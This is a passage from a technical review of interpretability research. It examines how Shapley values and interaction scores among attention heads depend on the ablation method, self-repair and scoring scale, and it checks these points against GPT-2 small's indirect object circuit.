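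Another possible explanation is that most of the important heads in layers 30 to 32 are in one layer. Most of their interactions would then be within that layer, even if heads in different layers interact just as readily.

### Do interactions help with pruning?

Butler and colleagues then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep. Because the model includes interactions, the value of keeping a head depends on which others are kept, so they used an optimisation program to find the set with the highest predicted accuracy. They compared this method with two others. LASSO fits one additive score per head and sets the least useful scores to zero, so its best set is the heads with the highest scores. The other method took the best of 5,000 random sets of the required size.

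ProxySPEX had the highest accuracy on 111 separate test questions in every comparison. The poster marks these leads, apparently over LASSO, in percentage points:

| Layers | 50% of heads kept | 66% kept | 83% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| 14–16 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 30–32 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

One test question is worth 0.9 points, so five of the nine leads are three questions or fewer. The 11-point lead, about 12 questions, is much more convincing. The results with more heads kept also depend on extrapolation, because only about four of 5,000 random sets would include at least 64 of the 96 heads, and practically none would include 80.

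The average lead shrinks from 5.7 points in the early layers to 4.0 in the middle and 2.3 in the late layers, while the share of interaction energy grows. This is possible because energy shares do not measure how much accuracy varies overall. If removing late heads hardly changes accuracy, interactions could make up half of the variation and still offer little to gain. The pruning results show that interactions help in choosing heads, but not that they matter more in absolute terms in deeper layers.

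### The indirect object circuit

An interaction is easier to interpret when the roles of the heads are known. The best-known example is the set of heads in GPT-2 small that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers still use this task, called indirect object identification, as a test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

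Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked backwards from the output to find the heads involved. For each head, they replaced only the signal it sends directly to a chosen later component, using the head's output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. They then measured how much the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" changed. With this method, which they call path patching, they found a circuit of 26 heads in seven roles. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

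| Role | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | look from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | send a similar signal, using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | read that signal and steer later heads away from "John" |
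| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | take over when the name movers are off |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. The model kept 87 per cent of its original margin of 3.56 when Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, and found some, usually mixing several roles, for which the two margins differed by up to 3.09. The circuit therefore misses some interactions even though it does the task well.

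### Every coalition of ten heads

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, chose ten heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, induction head 5.5, duplicate-token head 3.0 and previous-token head 4.11. Only three of the 45 pairs are in the same layer. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its average output on sentences with altered names, and measured the margin for all 1,024 coalitions in five runs with different prompts.

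The heads outside the chosen ten apparently stay on throughout. When Aghilar and colleagues repeated the analysis with 26 heads, head 8.6's contribution to the empty coalition fell from 0.467 to 0.017. This drop would make little sense if all the other heads were off in both cases.

They argue that one signed number per pair can hide different kinds of cooperation, so they give each pair two scores. Using the joint effect δ defined earlier, these are

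$$\text{synergy}_{ij}=\max_T\,\max\bigl(\delta_{ij}(T),0\bigr),\qquad \text{redundancy}_{ij}=\max_T\,\max\bigl(-\delta_{ij}(T),0\bigr)$$

In the three-head example, the joint effect of A and B is −6 or −10, depending on C. The pair therefore has a redundancy of 10 and a synergy of 0.

With ten heads, each pair's score comes from the most extreme of the 256 coalitions of the other eight. This can reveal an interaction that averaging would cancel out, but it does not show how common the interaction is. A pair with a joint effect of 0.3 in only one coalition gets the same score as a pair with 0.3 in all of them. The most extreme coalition may also be one with most of the ten heads off.

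The table gives the average scores for selected combinations of roles:

| Roles | Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Name mover and S-inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
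| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |

The highest average synergy, 0.383, is only about a tenth of the margin that Wang and colleagues measured in the full model.

### Which interactions match the circuit?

Among pairs of heads with different roles, the three highest synergies are between roles that Wang and colleagues had already linked in chains. The S-inhibition heads read the signals of the duplicate-token and induction heads, and head 5.5 relies on head 4.11. The scores recover these links without information about which head reads from which. This is a good test of the method, but it adds no new links to the circuit.

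Aghilar and colleagues name heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with a synergy minus redundancy of 0.193. That can't be right, because this is one of four pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads that average 0.380, so the other three must average about 0.44.

Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 both mark the earlier "John", which may also explain their redundancy, but Wang and colleagues' ablations suggest that the two roles are not simply interchangeable. In these tests the circuit started with a margin of 2.62, lower than the 87 per cent figure implies. Ablating all three duplicate-token heads lowered it to 0.60, and ablating all four induction heads lowered it to 0.97. If either role could replace the other, neither ablation would lower the margin much.

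The joint effect of the two roles is 2.62 − 0.60 − 0.97 plus the margin with both roles ablated, so it is negative only if that margin is below −1.05. Without the S-inhibition heads, which pass on both signals, the margin is 0.24, so the margin with both roles ablated is probably well above −1.05. The two roles as a whole therefore seem synergistic.

The result for one pair can still be correct. The other duplicate-token and induction heads stay on in the ten-head test, so they may already supply most of the signal. Either 3.0 or 5.5 would then have less to add once the other is on. With 26 heads in the game, the 12 pairs of duplicate-token and induction heads have both synergy (0.198 on average) and redundancy (0.244).

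Aghilar and colleagues also expected heads with the same role to be mainly redundant, and parts of their paper report that they are. Their own numbers show more synergy than redundancy both among the name movers and among the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues' ablations allow a check for three of the roles. The table compares what each head adds to the margin when it is the only head of its role in the circuit with what all the heads of that role add together:

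| Role | Sum of separate contributions | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 2.81 | 2.02 |
| Previous-token | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| S-inhibition | 2.26 | 2.38 |

The duplicate-token heads overlap considerably, while the S-inhibition heads are nearly additive, with slight synergy, so heads with the same role are not necessarily backups for one another. The S-inhibition result agrees with Aghilar and colleagues' scores but not with their description of those heads as substitutes.

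### Are the name movers invisible?

Aghilar and colleagues' main claim about the circuit is that three heads (4.11, 9.9 and 10.0) are "nearly invisible" to first-order tests, which examine one head at a time. Their version of such a test adds one head while the other nine are ablated. Wang and colleagues did the opposite, removing heads from a working circuit:

| Head | Change in margin when added to the ablated circuit | Drop in margin when removed from the working circuit |
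|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| 10.0 | −0.24 | 0.35 (with 9.9 already removed) |
| 4.11 | −0.02 | 0.87 |

Removing head 4.11 alone therefore cuts the circuit's margin by a third. Wang and colleagues had also ranked heads 9.9 and 10.0 among the three main name movers by testing one head at a time.

The chain explains the difference, because without the S-inhibition heads, the name movers have no signal to avoid "John". When Wang and colleagues reversed the information those heads send, the name movers copied "John" instead of "Mary", and the margin fell from 3.55 to −3.16. So a name mover turned on before the S-inhibition heads may help the wrong answer as much as the right one. Similarly, head 4.11 is useful only if an induction head can read its output.

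Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to explain why restoring a component and breaking it can give different results. If two components form an AND gate, both have to work, so restoring either one in a broken run has no effect, but breaking either one in a working run does. If they form an OR gate, one is enough, so restoring either one has an effect, but breaking either one does not. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore combine the two tests. They assign connections that matter only when broken to AND gates and those that matter only when restored to OR gates, and they treat those that matter in both tests as additive. They found that OR gates usually link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often link different functions that the task requires.

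Chen and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits start from a working run. These heads would be undetectable only with the less common test, which does not. Even in that test, head 10.0 has an effect of −0.235, larger in magnitude than the 0.222 of S-inhibition head 7.3, so "nearly invisible" describes it poorly. With 26 heads in the game, heads 9.9 and 10.0 have effects of −0.525 and −0.616.

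Aghilar and colleagues also report a perfect rank correlation between their first-order scores and activation patching. As they acknowledge, the two are the same quantity by definition, so the correlation is not evidence of agreement with Wang and colleagues' results. Aghilar and colleagues' 1,024 scores already include the ten coalitions with a single head missing. Comparing these with the full set would show whether removing any one of the three heads has a detectable effect on a working model.

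### Backup heads and negative heads

The circuit's best-documented redundancy is between the name movers and their backups. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5 per cent. They then searched again and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects that had no other role. Only four of these behave much like name movers; two others attend to both names equally, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. The backups provide only part of the compensation, because the negative name movers also pushed less against the right answer after the ablation, and one of them, 10.7, began to support it.

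Aghilar and colleagues' ten-head game can't detect this redundancy because none of the eight backups is a player. If the backups stay on in every coalition, they may also make the name movers look less useful. Head 9.6 never raises the margin by more than 0.19, and in its worst coalition it lowers the margin by 1.21. Aghilar and colleagues explain the negative value by describing 9.6 as a backup, although Wang and colleagues identified it as a main name mover. The earlier study also contains some evidence that 9.6 can be harmful, since removing it after 9.9 and 10.0 raised the circuit's margin from 1.91 to 2.11.

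The larger game does not settle the matter. Its 26 heads omit three of the eight backups in Wang and colleagues' circuit (9.7, 10.2 and 11.9) and include three heads from outside it. The table of average scores by role covers 141 of the 325 pairs and includes none with the heads labelled as backups. The clearest measurement of this redundancy still comes from Gong and colleagues, who removed the name movers and backups together.

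The 26-head game produces one result that the smaller game could not. The negative name movers and S-inhibition heads have an average synergy minus redundancy of −0.877, which Aghilar and colleagues interpret as redundancy. The circuit suggests a different explanation, because a negative name mover suppresses whichever name it attends to. Without S-inhibition it may attend to "John", and suppressing the wrong name helps. Once the S-inhibition heads direct its attention to "Mary", it suppresses the right answer. The per-head scores fit this explanation, since the two negative heads raise the margin by 1.05 and 1.17 when added to the ablated circuit but lower it by 2.02 and 1.53 in their worst coalitions.

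If this is right, the negative joint effect arises because one role makes the other harmful, not because either can replace the other. Treating them as backups when pruning would be a serious mistake. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, ablating the two negative name movers raises the margin from 2.62 to 4.07, while ablating the four S-inhibition heads lowers it to 0.24.

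## How far do the results depend on how a part is switched off and scored?

A coalition's score depends on what the switched-off units send to later layers and on how researchers measure performance. The main studies differ in both respects:

| Study | Output of a switched-off unit | Score | Examples behind the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and Zou | its average output | mainly accuracy | 25,000 images, or 25 for a single class |
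| Held and Yang | zero | accuracy | 512 per language |
| Fekete and Bjerva | zero | accuracy | 100 sentence pairs per construction |
| Butler and colleagues | zero, with the remaining heads scaled up | accuracy | 120 questions |
| Qu and colleagues | a plain average of what it could copy | log-odds | 300 per dataset |
| Aghilar and colleagues | its average output on altered sentences | margin between two names | five sets of prompts |

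### Zero is not a neutral value

Suppose a head always writes either 9 or 11, and the difference carries useful information. A later neuron has learned to subtract 10, so it only produced −1 or 1 during training. If researchers zero the head, the neuron produces −10, a value that the layers after it did not receive in training. If they instead replace the head's output with its average of 10, the neuron produces 0, which removes the information with little other effect.

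Now suppose the head always writes exactly 10. It carries no information about the input, but zeroing it still makes the neuron produce −10. If the score falls, the head gets a positive leave-one-out effect, which counts the damage from the ablation as importance. With mean ablation, the effect is exactly zero.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes in general terms how zeroing removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A head can therefore rank high under one method and low under the other. Both methods are valid, because later layers may need the average output.

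Zeroing is easy to justify for pruning because the finished model runs with the pruned heads zeroed. Held and Yang's accuracy gains on test data are therefore real, whatever zeroing does to later layers. Their explanation for the gains is less certain, since a head could have a negative value because its constant output is harmful on this task rather than because it responds to patterns from another language. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would help separate these two explanations.

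Qu and colleagues' uniform attention removes less than either method, because the head still copies an average of the tokens' content, which depends on the input. In a film review, that average may carry much of the sentiment, so a useful head could appear to contribute little. Their appendix repeats the calibration with zeroed heads on six multiple-choice tests. Accuracy was the same on three and lower by 0.17 to 0.35 points on the others. Final accuracy therefore hardly depends on the ablation, but the dividends, which weren't compared, could still differ considerably.

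### How much damage comes from the replacement value?

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation causes damage. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing gives later layers false or contradictory information, so they process the input as if it were a different one or behave in ways they never did in training.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a unit's output with the constant that does the least damage, which they find by gradient descent. Any replacement that ignores the input deletes the same information, so they attribute all damage beyond this minimum to spoofing. They tested the heads and neuron layers of GPT-2 small on completing "Mary and John" sentences. They also compared each method with a counterfactual ablation, which uses the unit's output on the same sentence with different names.

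| Replacement | Minimum damage as a share of this method's damage (median unit) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Output on a random other input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, spoofing accounts for almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical unit and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation. The correlations matter more for ranking units, and zeroing has the lowest correlation as well. However, Li and Janson measured damage as the distance from the intact model's predictions. A replacement can shift the probabilities a long way without changing the answer, so spoofing's share could be quite different in a study of accuracy. This distance also can't reveal interference, since the intact model has the best possible score by definition.

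The method is also hard to combine with Shapley values. The best constant for one head depends on which other heads are switched off, so each coalition would need its own set of constants. Li and Janson consider it impractical to tune constants for every candidate circuit.

Other comparisons suggest that the strongest effects stay the strongest when the method changes, although their sizes change. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups and tested its recall of facts. The neurons in the first layer ranked first with zeroing, mean ablation and swapping in outputs from another input, but the size of the effects varied by method.

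The choice of ablation can also change which method of scoring units looks best. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), some gradient-based methods did well when the researchers replaced activations with those from another input, but much less well when they replaced them with zeros. A comparison of Shapley values and gradients that uses only one kind of ablation may therefore not hold for other kinds.

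### How much do later units repair?

Even with an ideal replacement value, later units would still respond to the change, and their response can offset part of the ablation's effect. Researchers measure this self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the logit of the correct token if nothing else changes. The total effect is how far that logit falls after the ablation. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3.

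McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they removed a middle layer, where self-repair was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. They had trained the model without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout, which earlier researchers had suggested as its cause.

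Self-repair also follows the loss of a single head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several models on ordinary text and found self-repair in many of the later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the network overcompensated, so ablating a head that directly supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

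Part of this repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before producing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, a step called normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If L is the right token's original logit, d is the head's direct effect and r is the old size divided by the new one, the change in the logit is

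$$\Delta=(r-1)L-rd$$

Suppose L is 20 and d is 0.5. If r is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.11. If r is 1.03, it rises by 0.085, and a helpful head appears harmful. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined closely, the stream shrank on 91 per cent of tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, 99 per cent when they used mean ablation and 100 per cent when they set the output to zero.

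They estimate normalisation's share at about 30 per cent, but they sometimes describe this as a share of the head's direct effect and sometimes as a share of the self-repair. They limit the values for individual tokens to between 0 and 100 per cent, and advise treating the result as a rough indication. The problem affects margins and log-odds more than accuracy, because the final normalisation scales all logits by about the same factor and so rarely changes which answer comes first.

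In the best-studied circuit, most of the repair is not a side effect of normalisation. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads in GPT-2 small with the normalisation fixed at its original value. The backups kept about 80 per cent of their increase in importance, and the method separated them from other heads better, scoring 0.983 instead of 0.941. When the researchers removed the main heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does offset some of the loss.

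### What does self-repair do to the scores?

Self-repair can have opposite causes, as two invented networks show. In the first, when a head is switched off, a backup restores 70 per cent of what it supplied. In the second, an eraser always cancels 70 per cent of what the head writes, so switching off the head also ends the cancelling. Rushing and Nanda found many neurons that act like the eraser, and these resemble the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

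| Units on | Score with a backup | Score with an eraser |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| head only | 1 | 1 |
| other unit only | 0.7 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0.3 |

In both networks, the head has a leave-one-out effect of 0.3 and a Shapley value of 0.65, and the pair has an interaction index of −0.7. The two cases differ in the other unit's Shapley value, which is 0.35 for the backup and −0.35 for the eraser.

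Averaging over coalitions helps here because the other unit is a player. But most studies of heads do not treat neurons and normalisation as players, so both stay on in every coalition. If the eraser always stays on, the head contributes 0.3 whichever other parts are on, and averaging does not change that. This omission could matter a lot, since in layer 23 of the 32-layer model that McGrath and colleagues studied, almost all of the response to an ablation came from neurons.

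A unit outside the game that repairs the loss of a head can also create an interaction between heads that do separate work. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the score, and a later unit that always stays on can restore up to 1 of what is lost. The score is 2 with both heads on, 2 with only one on and 1 with neither. The pair's index is 2 − 2 − 2 + 1, or −1, so the heads appear redundant although neither can do the other's work. Qu and colleagues' games could have this problem because all the later layers stay on.

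Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that when a test changes a single component, the measured effect includes interaction effects, which depend on the state of the other components. In GPT-2's name circuit, these interactions can make a component appear to have no effect or inflate its importance. They also find that each obvious remedy, such as adjusting the estimate or grouping components differently, fails in predictable cases.

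### Does averaging cure the problem or move it?

When the backups are players, a Shapley value corrects for self-repair by including networks in which the backups are off. Those networks may be very unlike the one people use. Suppose a head in a 144-head model has eight perfect backups. If all the heads are switched on in random order, that head comes on before all eight backups only one time in nine. In those cases, an average of 13.5 of the other 135 heads are already on, so the correction comes mainly from networks with about nine tenths of their heads off.

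Held and Yang's rule of keeping at least half the heads avoids such networks but also removes the correction. All eight backups would be off in only about one sample in 3,000, so the head's estimated value would be close to its leave-one-out effect of zero. The estimate would be higher for a head with one or two backups, because they would all be off more often.

The method of ablation also matters most for the scores of small coalitions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared two tests of the components behind a prediction. Removing those components gave 81 per cent with zeroing, 74 per cent with mean ablation and 75 per cent with outputs from other inputs. When only those components were kept and everything else was ablated, the prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeroing, 5 per cent with mean ablation and 3 per cent with outputs from other inputs. Zeroing does best partly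 because it also removes components that oppose the prediction, so the right answer can have a higher logit than in the intact model. A small coalition's high score may therefore reflect the absence of other components more than the effect of its own.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar case in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Keeping only one selected set of heads and zeroing the rest preserved 70 per cent of the model's accuracy, but zeroing only that set reduced accuracy by just 6 per cent. The set therefore seems nearly sufficient but also nearly unnecessary. The paper notes that this could reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads outside the set.

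Averaging over coalitions therefore moves much of the problem elsewhere instead of solving it. Gong and colleagues' approach is more realistic when researchers already suspect which heads have backups, because removing only the three main heads exposes the backups and leaves 141 heads running. But when they removed other sets of three heads at similar depths that caused similar damage, their method no longer found the backups. Its average score was 0.40, worse than guessing.

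### Can the scale of the score create an interaction?

Researchers can measure the same predictions as probabilities, log-odds or correct answers. Suppose that two heads each add 2 to the log-odds of the right answer, whether or not the other is on. On that scale they do not interact. The table converts their scores to probabilities for three different starting points:

| Log-odds with neither head | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Interaction in probability |
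|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |

The same two heads appear redundant on an easy question and synergistic on a hard one. In the first row, one head alone provides most of the available probability, so the second can add little. In the last row, the first head raises the answer's probability only to a level where a further contribution has a large effect.

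Accuracy is a more extreme case because an answer can only be right or wrong. Take a question with two possible answers, which the model gets right when the log-odds of the correct answer are above 0. If the log-odds start at −1, either head is enough to correct the answer, and the pair's interaction score is −1. If they start at −3, both heads are needed, and the interaction score is +1. Over a whole dataset, the positive and negative scores may cancel out or one kind may dominate, depending on the difficulty of the questions as well as on the heads.

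This matters most for Butler and colleagues, who scored by accuracy and reported interactions. They found that interaction energy increases in deeper layers, but part of that increase could come from how many questions are near the threshold in each game. Their pruning results are not affected, because the aim there was to predict accuracy itself.

For Ghorbani and Zou, Held and Yang, and Fekete and Bjerva, the scale affects individual Shapley values instead. Suppose that a head lowers the log-odds of the correct answer from 6 to 3 on one question and raises them from −0.5 to 0.5 on another. The head is harmful when scored by log-odds, which it lowers by 1 on average, but helpful when scored by accuracy, because it corrects one answer and spoils none.

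Qu and colleagues' log-odds avoid the ceiling at 100 per cent, but their average can depend heavily on questions the model already answers confidently. Raising a probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than raising it from 50 to 90 per cent.

Log-odds can also create interactions when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose three answers have equal logits, and one head lowers the first wrong answer's logit by 2 while another head lowers the second's by 2. The log-odds of the right answer are −0.69 with neither head, −0.13 with only one and 1.31 with both, so the pair's index is +0.87. Lowering one wrong answer's logit raises the log-odds more when the other's has already been lowered. This interaction, which one could call cooperation, arises entirely in the final scoring, because each head has the same effect on the logits whether or not the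 other is on.

Aghilar and colleagues used the margin between two logits, which is arguably a more natural scale for their task. McGrath and colleagues show that the layers' direct contributions to the logits add together if the normalisation stays fixed, so an interaction in the margin must come from normalisation or from units responding to one another.

Some interactions remain on any scale that scores better predictions above worse ones. One example is a head that has no effect on a question when its backup is on but helps when the backup is off. Another is a head that helps in one coalition and harms in another. Accuracy can miss these interactions because it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. When a head helps in both coalitions but helps less in one, the sign of the interaction may depend on the scale, so researchers should check it on at least two scales.

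The choice of score also affects comparisons between tasks. Ghorbani and Zou found a rank correlation of 0.3 between filters' values for ordinary accuracy and for adversarial attacks, and concluded that filters interact differently on attacked images. But they subtracted ordinary accuracy from their attack score, so a filter equally valuable for both would get an attack score of zero. The low correlation therefore understates how much the two tasks rely on the same filters.

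### Would the results repeat on other data?

Sampling more coalitions makes the values more precise for the examples used, but those examples may still be unrepresentative. Held and Yang's confidence intervals account only for error from sampling coalitions. Suppose removing a head corrects 15 of the 512 answers and makes 10 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by about 1 percentage point, but the standard error from the choice of examples is also about 1 point. Averaging over coalitions reduces this error somewhat if the head affects different examples in each, but can't eliminate it.

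If Held and Yang's three runs all used the same 512 examples, their agreement could partly reflect chance features of that sample. The accuracy gains on separate test data support the list of harmful heads as a whole, but not the value given to each head.

Fekete and Bjerva's profiles are more sensitive to the choice of sentences, because each value comes from only 100 sentence pairs. They could test how stable the profiles are by estimating them on two separate sets of sentences, much as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did with their units.

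A dividend's error grows quickly with the size of the coalition. The dividend of all eight groups in a layer adds and subtracts 256 scores. If each score had an independent error of 0.1, the dividend's error would be 16 times as large, or 1.6. Qu and colleagues score every coalition on the same examples, so some of the error probably cancels, but they select the largest of 255 dividends, which favours dividends inflated by chance. They report that more validation data did not noticeably improve the calibrated model, which suggests that 300 examples per dataset are enough for calibration, though not necessarily for precise dividends.

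Even with unlimited examples, the values would describe only the kind of data used. Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup heads in GPT-2's name circuit sometimes copy names in ordinary text without any ablation, so heads that act as backups on one kind of sentence may be main contributors on another. The neurons that repair a loss also vary with the text. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a small model and looked at the tokens with the most repair. No neuron ranked among the top ten repairers on more than 16 per cent of those tokens.

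Gong and colleagues tested their scores on new prompts by comparing each head's score with how much repair it provided, using four kinds of heads with different roles. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. Their method works very well on the circuit where it was first tested, but it only weakly predicts which heads will compensate elsewhere.

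## What can a score for each pair not show?

Even an exact pair score, free of the problems of ablation and scale, reduces many measurements to one number. The lost information matters most when the score is negative, when three or more units work together, and when the network can reasonably be divided into units in more than one way.

### Two meanings of a negative score

Two hypothetical pairs of units have the same interaction index for different reasons. In the first pair, each unit is a backup for the other. In the second, each unit is useful alone, but the two interfere with each other.

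| Units on | Backups | Saboteurs |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 6 | 3 |
| B only | 6 | 3 |
| both | 6 | 0 |

The index is −6 for both pairs: 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 for the backups and 0 − 3 − 3 + 0 for the saboteurs. But removing one backup leaves the score unchanged, while removing one saboteur raises it by 3. The negative name movers and S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are probably more like the saboteurs, since one role makes the other harmful.

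With only two units, the Shapley values resolve the ambiguity, because they are 3 for each backup and 0 for each saboteur. Together with the index, they are enough to reconstruct the whole table. In larger networks, the Shapley values and the index are not enough to reconstruct the table, but leave-one-out effects still help resolve the ambiguity. In this example, they are 0 for each backup and −3 for each saboteur.

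The ambiguity is worse when a study removes parts from the intact model and compares the effects. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and selected parts of the neuron layers in medical language models, separately and then together. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.806 smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which the paper interprets as redundancy. The published ratio implies a sum of about 7.6 and a joint effect of about 5.8.

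If these effects are losses of performance, perfect backups would produce the opposite result, a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects, as Gong and colleagues found for the name movers and their backups. We would expect a joint effect smaller than the sum if both parts were needed for the same job, because removing either would do as much damage as removing both. The paper describes the result as a single unreplicated measurement, but repeating it would not show which explanation is right.

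A signed score can also hide redundancy and synergy that occur together. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) studies this problem in information theory, where researchers divide what two sources reveal about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. The information from each source alone and from both together determines only the difference between synergy and redundancy. For example, suppose an output is 1 only when two random bits are both 1. Each bit alone gives 0.311 bits of information about the output, and together they give 0.811. Synergy therefore exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits, but redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, depending on the definition.

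This affects the study in which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found a synergistic core of attention heads. The study used the minimum mutual information definition, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* notes. This definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources provide alone. Van Santen and colleagues prove that it gives the largest redundancy and the largest synergy of any decomposition without negative parts. In their simulations of sources with purely additive effects on the log-odds, it gave synergy in 86 per cent of cases. That percentage does not carry over to the study of heads, which followed pairs of heads over time, because the simulations had a single target. But the amount of synergy in the heads may depend heavily on the definition.

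*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also measures synergy and redundancy separately for pairs of heads, but then ranks each head by its average synergy minus its average redundancy. A head with a lot of both can therefore rank the same as a head with neither.

### Three units that matter only together

Parity is the standard example of an effect that no pair can produce. The parity of three random bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Someone who knows two of the bits still has to guess the parity, because the third bit can reverse it.

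Aghilar and colleagues use parity to argue that signed pair scores are inadequate. The players in their theorem are the three input bits, not heads, and a random bit replaces any input that is off. A coalition's value is the average output, which is 0 or 1 when all three inputs are on and ½ otherwise. Apart from the constant ½ for the empty coalition, the only non-zero dividend therefore belongs to the group of three, and it is +½ or −½.

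The joint effect of any pair is 0 when the third bit is off and ±½ when it is on. The Shapley interaction index averages the two cases and gives each pair ±¼, which spreads the three-way effect over the pairs. According to the theorem, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 0, so its pair scores leave out the three-way effect.

The zero is correct only if the Shapley-Taylor calculation also scores groups of three. A pair's score is then its dividend, which is 0, and the group of three gets the full ±½, so nothing is hidden. If the calculation stops at pairs, the formula gives

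$$J_{ij}=\frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{0}{1}+\frac{\pm 1/2}{2}\right)=\pm\frac{1}{6}$$

Efficiency requires this result, because the single scores are all 0 and the three pair scores must add up to ±½. The proof in the appendix mentions an order of at least three, but the theorem does not. Researchers who calculate only pair scores would therefore see three interactions that look ordinary with either index.

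Aghilar and colleagues also trained small networks on parity and report that their own scores recover up to 411 times as much of the interaction as signed indices do. The theorem implies a much smaller advantage over the Shapley interaction index, since their synergy score for a pair is ½ and the index has magnitude ¼. The choice of value function probably explains the difference. They calculated the signed indices from the network's prediction, where the three-way effect is positive on half the inputs and negative on the other half, so it cancels when averaged. They calculated their own scores from the prediction error, which falls by ½ on every input when the third bit is added. If both methods used the error, the ratio would be about 2.

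Signed scores do have a real limitation, which a simpler example shows without any cancellation. In two invented networks of three interchangeable units, the score depends only on how many units are on:

| Units on | All three needed | Only pairs interact |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| any one | 0 | −1 |
| any two | 0 | 1 |
| all three | 6 | 6 |

In both networks, every unit has a Shapley value of 2 and every pair has a Shapley interaction index of 3. But the group of three has a dividend of 6 in the first network and 0 in the second. You could not tell from the Shapley values and pair indices which network had the three-way effect.

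By contrast, *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) reports that consistent patterns across pairs can reveal interactions among three or more units. It examines how each unit's contribution changes with the order in which the units are added. The claim is plausible if the method keeps the separate contributions instead of only their averages. In the example, successive units add 0, 0 and 6 in the first network and −1, 2 and 5 in the second.

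The other option is to measure groups of three directly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs but 487,344 groups of three, and each group can behave differently depending on which other heads are on. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) measured some groups of three in a model of biological cells, using learned features as the units. The effect of ablating features together was on average 74 per cent of the sum of their separate effects for pairs, and 59 per cent for groups of three from the same biological pathway. The third ablation usually added almost nothing once the other two features were off.

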